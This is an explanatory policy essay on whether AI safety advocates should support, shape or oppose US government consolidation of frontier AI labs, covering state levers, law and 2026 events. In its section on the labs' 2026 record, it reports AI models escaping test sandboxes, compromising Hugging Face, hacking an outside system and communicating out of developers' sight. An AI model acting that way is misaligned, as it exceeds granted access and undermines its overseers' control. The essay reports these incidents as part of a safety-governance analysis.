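# Should AI safety advocates welcome, shape or resist government consolidation of frontier AI?

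## What is government consolidation of AI, and what stances can safety advocates take?

Government consolidation of AI means merging frontier AI development, now spread over several companies, into one project or a few under government direction. These companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government in question is usually that of the United States. Such a project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work, and perhaps superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and policy staff whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They disagree about whether consolidation is desirable.

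Three people who fear such a catastrophe take very different stances on government consolidation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, objects to leaving it with oligarchs, and wants the state to take over the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites expert warnings of human extinction and designs safeguards for an American state project, but takes no position on whether the project should exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks that under present conditions people will more likely than not lose control of AI. Yet in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he opposed any monopoly on AI, whether held by a few chief executives "or maybe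 one president".

The argument began on internet forums. In one early exchange, a newcomer proposed that the US government ban private companies from building AGI and hire their researchers into a single new agency. The newcomer reasoned that AGI is a winner-takes-all contest, so competing companies put speed before safety, and an agency with fewer rivals could spend more time making the system safe. Someone replied with three drawbacks. The government spends about $6 trillion a year, compared with $0.2 trillion for Google's parent company, so a takeover could bring in far more money and speed up the work. Nations might race with more hostility than companies do, perhaps violently. And officials knew and cared less about extinction risk than the labs did. The same person thought most people worried about such risks would oppose nationalization for now, but that this could change.

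In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government-run "Manhattan Project for AI" in his essay *Situational Awareness*. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan-style programme to reach AGI. By 2026 the dispute had reached the general press. In June Adam Thierer argued against any takeover in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, to spread power across more companies and countries. In August Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, and Ackerman took a similar position in October.

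### A ladder of state involvement

A government can gain a great deal of influence over a lab without buying it. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) lists thirteen families of policy levers, each ranging from light to heavy. For most purposes, a scale with eight levels is enough.

The mildest form of government involvement is a duty to report. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a measure of the computation used in training) to notify the government of their plans and disclose the results of safety tests. The order did not specify which tests to run, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

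Testing before release gives officials access to the model itself. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which labs can give the government 30 days with a model for classified testing. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review) says the order rejects licensing, so officials may examine a model but gain no formal power to block its release. Two months later, five senators were still asking how the scheme was supposed to work (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

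Security mandates affect how a lab operates day to day. A standard clause in US defense contracts already requires suppliers to follow set cybersecurity practices and report incidents. A similar rule for AI would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The next form of consolidation is procurement leverage, the pressure a very large customer can apply. Early in 2026, the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

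Government shareholdings are the fifth rung. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the President showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. The terms of a stake can matter more than its size, since even a tiny holding carries a veto over major decisions if it is a "golden share".

Compelled production rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President require companies to prioritize national defense orders. The clearest example is a hypothetical from Hastings-Woodhouse, in which a government uses the Act to claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else can train a frontier model. She writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

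On the seventh rung, the government merges the labs' work into one project. The usual model is the Manhattan Project. Senator Mark Warner cited it when, as chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he wondered aloud about merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. He observed that the country had run one Manhattan Project, not three.

The form of consolidation that gives the government the most control is outright ownership, or nationalization in the strict sense. The US government did this with failing railroads in 1976, through a company called Conrail. Schneier and Sanders would have the government nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if investors turn away from the companies.

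Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in government control through rules, contracts, security demands and shareholdings, while the companies stay private. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization* objected that ordinary monitoring and government contracts hardly deserve the name, and that people who would accept some oversight might balk at it under that label. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits many of the individual measures badly. It works better for a combination of measures, and a government need not move through the stages of control in order.

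### Ownership, control and consolidation

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. Ownership is about who holds the shares. Control is about who decides what models a lab trains, who may use them and when they are released. Consolidation is about how many projects there are.

A government can control frontier AI without owning the companies that build it. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which remained a private company. The Cairo Review concludes from the episode that the two sides are now fighting over authority over release more than ownership. Control can also be informal. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Seth Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each lab and asking, politely and off the record, to follow its progress. Export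 and secrecy laws would back the request, and Herd expects that few companies would want to test those laws in court.

A state can also own companies without merging them. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009, and the company went on competing with Ford. The Schneier and Sanders proposal names two labs and would leave Google and Meta as rivals to both. Conversely, if the government used the Defense Production Act to corner computing power, it would create a single project without buying a share in any company.

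These distinctions affect which policies a person supports or opposes. The best-known case against merging the labs, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, assumes heavy government involvement and suggests defense contracting and public-private partnerships as ways to achieve it without a single project. Kokotajlo goes further. He would have governments prohibit the rapid self-acceleration that could follow once AI automates AI research, and have the labs publish how they train their models. He wants this much state control partly so that more companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.

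### Welcoming, shaping and resisting

Some advocates welcome a state project, meaning that they call for one. Ackerman does so with few visible reservations, while others attach conditions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. It argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for governments to lead the project, for a coalition of democracies to run it, and for its charter to be temporary. A purely American programme would meet only some of these conditions, so a person can welcome a state project in principle and still oppose the one on offer.

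Advocates who shape consolidation work on the design of a state project without asking for one. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals include a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal power over the training of new models, risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and a protected channel for staff who dissent. She can propose these without believing that the project should start. But shaping can easily become welcoming, as it would if advocates publicized the reasons for government control. Herd thinks doing so may be one of the few ways people worried about AGI can have influence, but he has not decided whether they should.

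Shaping can also be done publicly or quietly. Hastings-Woodhouse published her design, so anyone can criticize it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, falls between the two. The published version has redactions, but it openly calls for oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can wield the technology unchecked. Fully quiet work consists of private briefings and draft plans that only officials read. It may reach the people who would run a project, and it avoids advertising the idea to everyone else, but outsiders cannot catch its mistakes.

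Resisting means trying to prevent consolidation, by arguing against it or by building alternatives that weaken the case for it. Safety advocates who resist consolidation seldom oppose regulation. Hadshar and Davidson, for example, are open to a rule under which several competing projects would each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. They call consolidation "probably net bad" and stress how unsure they are. Thierer, writing for R Street Institute, argues more generally against far-reaching political control of technology.

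An advocate's stance depends on how likely consolidation is, so it can change when the odds do. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if consolidation were inevitable, advocates would do better to push early for a good version of it, but they deny that it is inevitable. Someone who agrees with them has reason to resist now and switch to design work if a state project becomes close to certain. Advocates can also do both at once. Hadshar and Davidson recommend work that would be useful under one project or several, such as better protection of model weights and methods to stop anyone building secret loyalties into an AI system.

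### The dangers, and how much each one weighs

Four dangers do most of the work in these arguments.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. Merging the labs could ease the commercial race that tempts them to skimp on safety, or it could replace that race with one between states.

A terrorist could misuse a model to help design a pathogen, or a foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights. A single project could use the government's best security and might leave less to guard, but it would also give a rival state more reason to attack.

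War between great powers becomes more likely if one expects superintelligence to give the other a lasting military advantage. A national project might give the United States a long enough lead to slow AI development safely, or it might provoke China into speeding up its own development or blockading Taiwan.

Power concentration means that so few people control AI capability that others can no longer check how they use it. A single project close to the White House would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and a small group inside it might be able to seize power permanently.

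Kokotajlo adds a fifth, mass unemployment, but that follows from capable AI whoever builds it and so bears less on the choice.

Two people can agree on what a state project would do and still take opposite stances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both think the project would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth and add four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. One puts the risk of losing control at 50%, so she expects the project to remove ten points of risk and add four, and she welcomes it. The other puts it at 5%, so he expects the project to remove one point and add four, and he resists it. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a similar weighing of risks influenced their own verdict. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates,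 and they list the trade-off between risks among the ways they could be wrong.

But the weight an advocate gives each risk does not alone settle their stance. Kokotajlo's estimate for loss of control is at least as high as that of the first person in the example, yet he opposes a monopoly because the least bad plan he knows of is a verified slowdown agreed with China, with many companies at the frontier. He would dispute the assumption about how a state project affects the risk. The two people in the early forum exchange also disagreed on a factual question. One expected the end of racing between companies to outweigh any new racing between countries, and the other feared the reverse. Some advocates find the comparison too uncertain to act on. Hadshar and Davidson judge that the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between having one project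 and having several, which is a reason to work on design even for someone who hopes the project never starts.

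## How far has US government control gone, and how likely is a full takeover?

By December 2026 the US government had not taken over or merged any frontier labs. But over a period of about ten months it had threatened to commandeer one company's technology, barred that company's models from defense work, restricted access to a model it thought unsafe, and put the director of national intelligence in charge of its AI task force.

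### From the Genesis Mission to the White House Accord

The Genesis Mission was presented more like a Manhattan Project than any other government step on AI, but it involved the least control. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025, and in the order he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to build a platform for AI-driven science from the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's research data. Frontier labs take part as partners and suppliers, and officials gain no say over which models the labs train or whom they sell to.

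The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about control from the start. Anthropic had written its two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, into the contracts for its Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that term. He also warned that he could use the Defense Production Act to get the technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

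Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the courts reached different conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, she found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She struck that designation down on 27 August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic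 blacklist* (2026), she reasoned in part that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, instead sided with the government on the second designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court declined to pause the designation on 8 April, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The Pentagon can therefore use that law to keep a lab out of its own systems. Neither case tested whether the Pentagon could have forced Anthropic to hand over Claude.

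The dispute counts somewhat against predictions of nationalization. Hegseth wanted unrestricted use of a leading model and threatened to compel the company to allow it, but when the company refused, he banned the model instead of seizing it. The government also did not cut ties with the company completely. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

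Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release because it could find software flaws so well, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Trump administration responded with an order on government access to models before release. A draft that Politico published on 22 May proposed a 90-day window for this access. Industry objected, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

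The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials choose together. A lab that declines faces no penalty, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts. They also think the scheme could become the basis for heavier oversight.

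Officials soon went beyond what the order provides for. They directed a temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. The warning about this came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, according to press reports cited by The Cairo Review. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. It is unclear who in government has the authority to make such a decision. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access, even though the order calls it voluntary.

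The autumn measures were gentler. On 29 September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

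On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the President and his chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on two deadlines. Each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

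In November the administration was also planning to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). That is hard to reconcile with a plan to merge the leading labs into one secret project.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act gives the President strong powers to direct production but almost none to take ownership. He can put defense orders first and direct how industry allocates scarce materials, services and facilities. The Act also lets the government collect information from industry, which was the basis for the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which could help labs that agreed to pool their work. The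 original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

Hegseth never asked a court to decide whether the Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits. The regulations that implement the Act allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have relied on both exceptions, though the Pentagon could have answered that it wanted an existing product with one contract clause removed.

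The government would have to pay for any AI company it seized, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. Courts usually set this at market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the rule would probably cover model weights and training methods as well as buildings and chips. A seizure would still be possible, but very expensive. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025. The owners would also sue over the price, especially if government restrictions had already lowered it.

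The President would need legal authority too. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he defies its will. President Wilson had clearer legal authority when he took over the railroads in December 1917, under an act Congress had passed the year before.

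Congress has neither granted the President the power to seize an AI lab, as it did for Wilson with the railroads, nor refused it, as it did for Truman with the steel mills. A President who seized a lab today would probably lose in court, but perhaps too late to matter. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before the ruling, and in eight weeks officials inside a lab could copy its weights and most of its research.

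A lasting takeover would need Congress to provide both the money and the authority. So far, lawmakers have only proposed studying the idea. Several senators' bills would have federal agencies explore "potential nationalization" of AI. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems about right, because the phrase mentions nationalization as an option but gives no one the power to carry it out.

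### The case that a takeover is coming

Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*, includes dates, which makes it easier to check than most. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and lead officials to ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. By 2027 or 2028, the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He pictured a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which would not require formal nationalization.

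He argued that superintelligence would determine who wins wars, that no startup could protect it from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a weapon to a chief executive. He based the timing partly on early 2020, when officials played down Covid for weeks, then shut down the country and spent trillions within a few more weeks.

The first half of this forecast has held up well. Mythos provided the hacking demonstration in April 2026, talk of the Defense Production Act increased inside the administration, and the heads of several AI companies publicly discussed nationalization. There is no sign that the second half has begun, but this is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner because he predicted a sudden change and his deadline is up to two years away. The direction of policy is stronger evidence against him. He expected the government and the labs to combine, but in 2026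 the Pentagon expelled a leading lab from its supply chain and the White House signed a voluntary accord with six companies that remain separate.

Seth Herd's argument is less specific and has held up better. He expects national security officials to understand what AGI means for the balance of power before politicians do, and doubts they would stand by. Governments took control of nuclear weapons, and to a lesser extent missile technology, once their importance was clear. The NSA's use of Mythos is consistent with this argument. Herd also describes officials making polite, unofficial visits to the labs, which would produce something close to the executives' belief that they owe the government early access.

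Herd's argument supports a prediction of government control, but he thinks formal nationalization is too clumsy to be realistic. One of his own precedents is cryptography, which the government tried and failed to contain. He also leaves open whether officials would act in time. A participant in a related forum debate described how they might be too late, since the first system alarming enough to make the government act could appear when many groups already have the methods and chips to build their own.

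### The case that it is not

In an appendix to their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments that a single project is inevitable. One is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. They reply that there is room for a second as long as AGI earns more than double what it costs to build. If, to use made-up figures, AGI cost each project $300 billion to build and earned $700 billion in total, two equal rivals would earn $350 billion each and cover their costs. Competition usually lowers prices, however, so the threshold would be higher in practice. Hadshar and Davidson add that antitrust law works against a monopoly by default, and that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra expense.

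Another argument is that a lab whose AI automates AI research could pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this. They suggest outside oversight of the leading lab. They also suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation. The Accord's audits are a weak form of outside oversight, but neither the Accord nor the June order would require a leader to share anything with its competitors. The appendix therefore shows that a government could prevent this route to a single project, but the US government has so far done little to do so.

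The third argument is that national security will force the government to centralize. Their answer, that the government could be heavily involved without a merger, is the one best supported by the events of 2026. Officials have used contracts, classified testing, access restrictions and voluntary pledges while the companies have kept competing.

A critic of Aschenbrenner accepted in 2024 that AI would be essential to military power, but argued that the government need not take it over. Electricity, steel, explosives and computers are also essential, yet the government buys them from private companies and keeps secret only the last steps of turning them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees nearly the whole supply chain. If an AI model is a general input, useful to an army only once someone adds secret data and tools, the Pentagon can guard those additions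 and leave the model in private hands.

This comparison was stronger when models needed a lot of help to do anything dangerous. Mythos could plan and carry out multi-step cyberattacks, so less of the danger now comes from what the military adds. Someone replying to the critic also pointed out that a spy who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous training run, while no spy could steal an electricity industry. Both points are good reasons for state security around weights and large computing clusters, but weaker reasons for state ownership, because the government already holds private defense contractors to strict secrecy.

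Practical difficulties also make a purchase less likely. The Cairo Review lists unresolved questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust, and notes that the labs depend heavily on cloud contracts, chip supplies and energy deals. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, so it is not a separate company that the government could buy. Researchers can also resign. The article says a nationalized lab in China might lose its best people and fall behind despite privileged access to computing power, and American researchers have at least as many other places to go.

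### The triggers of a takeover

The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages. The government would first gain access to information about what the labs are doing, then set conditions on release, then bring part of the labs' work into classified programmes and direct some of their computing power. Government ownership would become a serious option only if those stages failed or there were a crisis. Four triggers could move Washington to the third stage or beyond, and their status as of December 2026 was as follows.

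| Trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold | Happened in cybersecurity with Mythos, which its own developer withheld from general release. |
| Officials lose sight of a major training run or jump in ability | Possible at any time, because disclosure is voluntary. In the Fable 5 case a cloud company reportedly alerted officials to the problem. |
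| The military comes to depend on frontier models | Partly true. Anthropic was at one point the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use, according to DW, yet the Pentagon still ordered its removal. |
| A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough | No shock has yet led to a takeover. The Cairo Review mentions possible Chinese access to Mythos but doubts that it was the main reason for the Fable 5 restriction. |

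The first trigger has already occurred without leading to a takeover. Officials responded with a voluntary testing scheme and a temporary restriction. In December, they judged that newer AI discoveries, in cryptography, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported.

The checklist oversimplifies military dependence, whose effect varies with how easily the Pentagon can replace a lab. Expelling Anthropic made sense only if the Pentagon expected other labs to fill the gap. While several companies offer models of similar quality, a refusal by one gives the Pentagon a reason to change supplier. If one lab pulled well ahead, the same refusal would give the Pentagon a much stronger reason to compel that lab to cooperate.

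The geopolitical trigger probably matters most. Aschenbrenner thought it fairly likely that discovering Chinese spies inside the labs would help set off the government project he predicted. Such a discovery would also win support from Congress, and without that support the other triggers can lead to orders and restrictions but not a lasting takeover.

### More control, ownership or a single project

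More control is very likely. It grew through most of 2026 under an administration that says it would rather not regulate, and each dispute has given officials a reason to want clearer powers. But it will not grow smoothly. Industry objections cut the access window from 90 days to 30, and Judge Lin showed that courts will sometimes stop an agency that overreaches. The best forecast on the evidence so far is the Cairo Review's, which expects the labs to become much like defense contractors, privately owned but subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

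The US government is unlikely to fully own a leading lab by the end of 2028, when Aschenbrenner's window closes. Full ownership would require a statute and a vast sum of money, and officials have been getting much of what they want without either. Minority stakes are much more plausible, given Trump's interest in them.

A single merged project is also unlikely in that period, though for different reasons. The cost of buying the labs is not much of a barrier, since they could pool their work under contract with antitrust protection. But fierce competitors would have to give up their independence while the administration is promoting them separately as exporters. A shock from China could overcome these obstacles faster than it could change who owns the companies. An advocate who watches only for a formal seizure might therefore miss a merger that takes the form of a joint venture agreed to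 by every lab.

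## Why do some safety advocates want a state AGI project?

Several of the best-known writers on a state AGI project expect one more than they want it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is a forecast and that he wishes heavy government involvement were unnecessary. But he also reluctantly supports the project, calling it the only sane option. He thinks it would be better to start early because officials would need a couple of years to secure and merge the labs. Jeremie and Edouard Harris focus mostly on preparing for a national project. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they ask how one could succeed and recommend security work that would be worth doing even without it.

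Others, like Ackerman, want an outright government takeover, and so do some people inside the labs. While the Harrises were researching an earlier report, published in March 2024, a researcher at a frontier lab took Jeremie aside during a tour and asked him to recommend nationalization. Other people called for it too, and many insiders complained that their employers were dismissing security concerns.

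### Racing between companies

If one lab delays a model to make it safer, it may lose customers, investors and its place at the frontier, and its rivals may build something just as dangerous anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three labs are each about to train a model with an independent 10% chance of escaping control. The chance of at least one escape is about 27%. If one lab stops and the others continue, the chance falls only to 19%. A single project facing the same 10% chance could eliminate that risk by stopping, and it would have no commercial rival to overtake it.

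Insiders describe this kind of pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises he guessed that the company's leaders knew Chinese spies had probably got in, but thought tighter security would make them lose the race, while poor security would bring only a minor penalty. Many other insiders doubted that their leaders, when under pressure to release a model, would act on signs that it was deceptive.

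Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but think the reduction might be small. Teams inside one project can still compete. Regulation can also restrain several companies at once. In the example above, a rule that stopped all three labs would work as well as merging them. Competition also sometimes rewards caution, since rivals scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

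Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow. Once AI automates AI research, he expects the situation to change every week and someone to have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. This is a good objection to safety standards that take years to write, but a weaker one to a standing regulator that can order a halt. He admits he is not confident that a government project would make these decisions competently.

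The racing argument therefore assumes that a government unable to regulate several labs well could still run one well. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that good regulation and a good state project go together, because both depend on government competence. A supporter could reply that a government can supervise its own staff more easily than it can get accurate information from companies. Lab researchers and officials both told the Harrises that some labs filter what the government learns, which is some evidence for this reply.

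### The labs' record in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to systems after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because a testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

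OpenAI had also missed problems inside the company. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its pre-release tests did not catch, and that the company had paused staff access to it. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI also trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and found out only after the attack on Hugging Face.

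The labs then slowed down. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace.

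These pauses count against the simplest version of the racing argument, that no lab will slow down while its rivals continue. But they are a poor reason to leave safety to the labs, because they came after failures and each company decided for itself how long to slow down and what counted as safe enough to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the changes were a good first step but that pacing should be predictable, verifiable and common to every frontier lab.

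In July more than 1,100 lab employees, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Some critics replied that the industry could simply stop the work itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The racing argument explains why the employees asked anyway, since a lab that stops its own work cannot make its rivals stop. But they asked for coordination, which does not require a state project.

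A merger would not have prevented most of these failures either. Government laboratories can also misconfigure a test or overlook a channel between models, and a classified project would have less reason to tell the public about such mistakes.

### Protection against foreign spies

Even a careful lab may be unable to stop a powerful state from stealing its best model, and that state could then ignore all the lab's precautions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five levels of security, based on the attackers each should stop. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a lab would need to reach the top three.

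| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Two independent layers of security; few people with access to the weights | About one year |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four layers; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Two to three years |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers; stored weights on an isolated network; supervised access for everyone | At least five years, with help from national security agencies |

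Limiting outgoing data makes model weights hard to steal because the files are so large. If the only link out of a secure network carried 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days, which gives guards time to notice. Research ideas are much harder to contain. Lab researchers told the Harrises that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, says a lab might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work to protect ideas from a capable state.

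In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and thought it would likely require help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies need this help because only a government can run sites with classified protections or use counterintelligence to find foreign agents among the staff, and because companies have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the rest of the country. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 would keep out any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state attacker.

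Over 12 months, the Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators to look for security weaknesses. One operator described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said both went unaddressed for months after staff reported them. The Harrises concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

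That conclusion is hard to check because it relies on unnamed sources and the published version is heavily redacted. It also dates from April 2025, and the Harrises acknowledged that most labs had already improved somewhat. The individual flaws are more convincing, but some hardly require a state project. Blocking the $20,000 attack, for example, would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The expensive problems are a better argument for state help. Level 5 probably requires new data centers, since experts doubt that existing ones can be upgraded. It also requires parts from trusted suppliers, and many components come from China.

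The Harrises propose a project in which the government partners with the labs, probably under the Department of Energy. Private investors would keep funding more capable models and earn a return from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, and would both protect the project and run operations against Chinese ones. Most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, thought the government would run the project badly day to day. The Harrises would therefore limit officials to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command.

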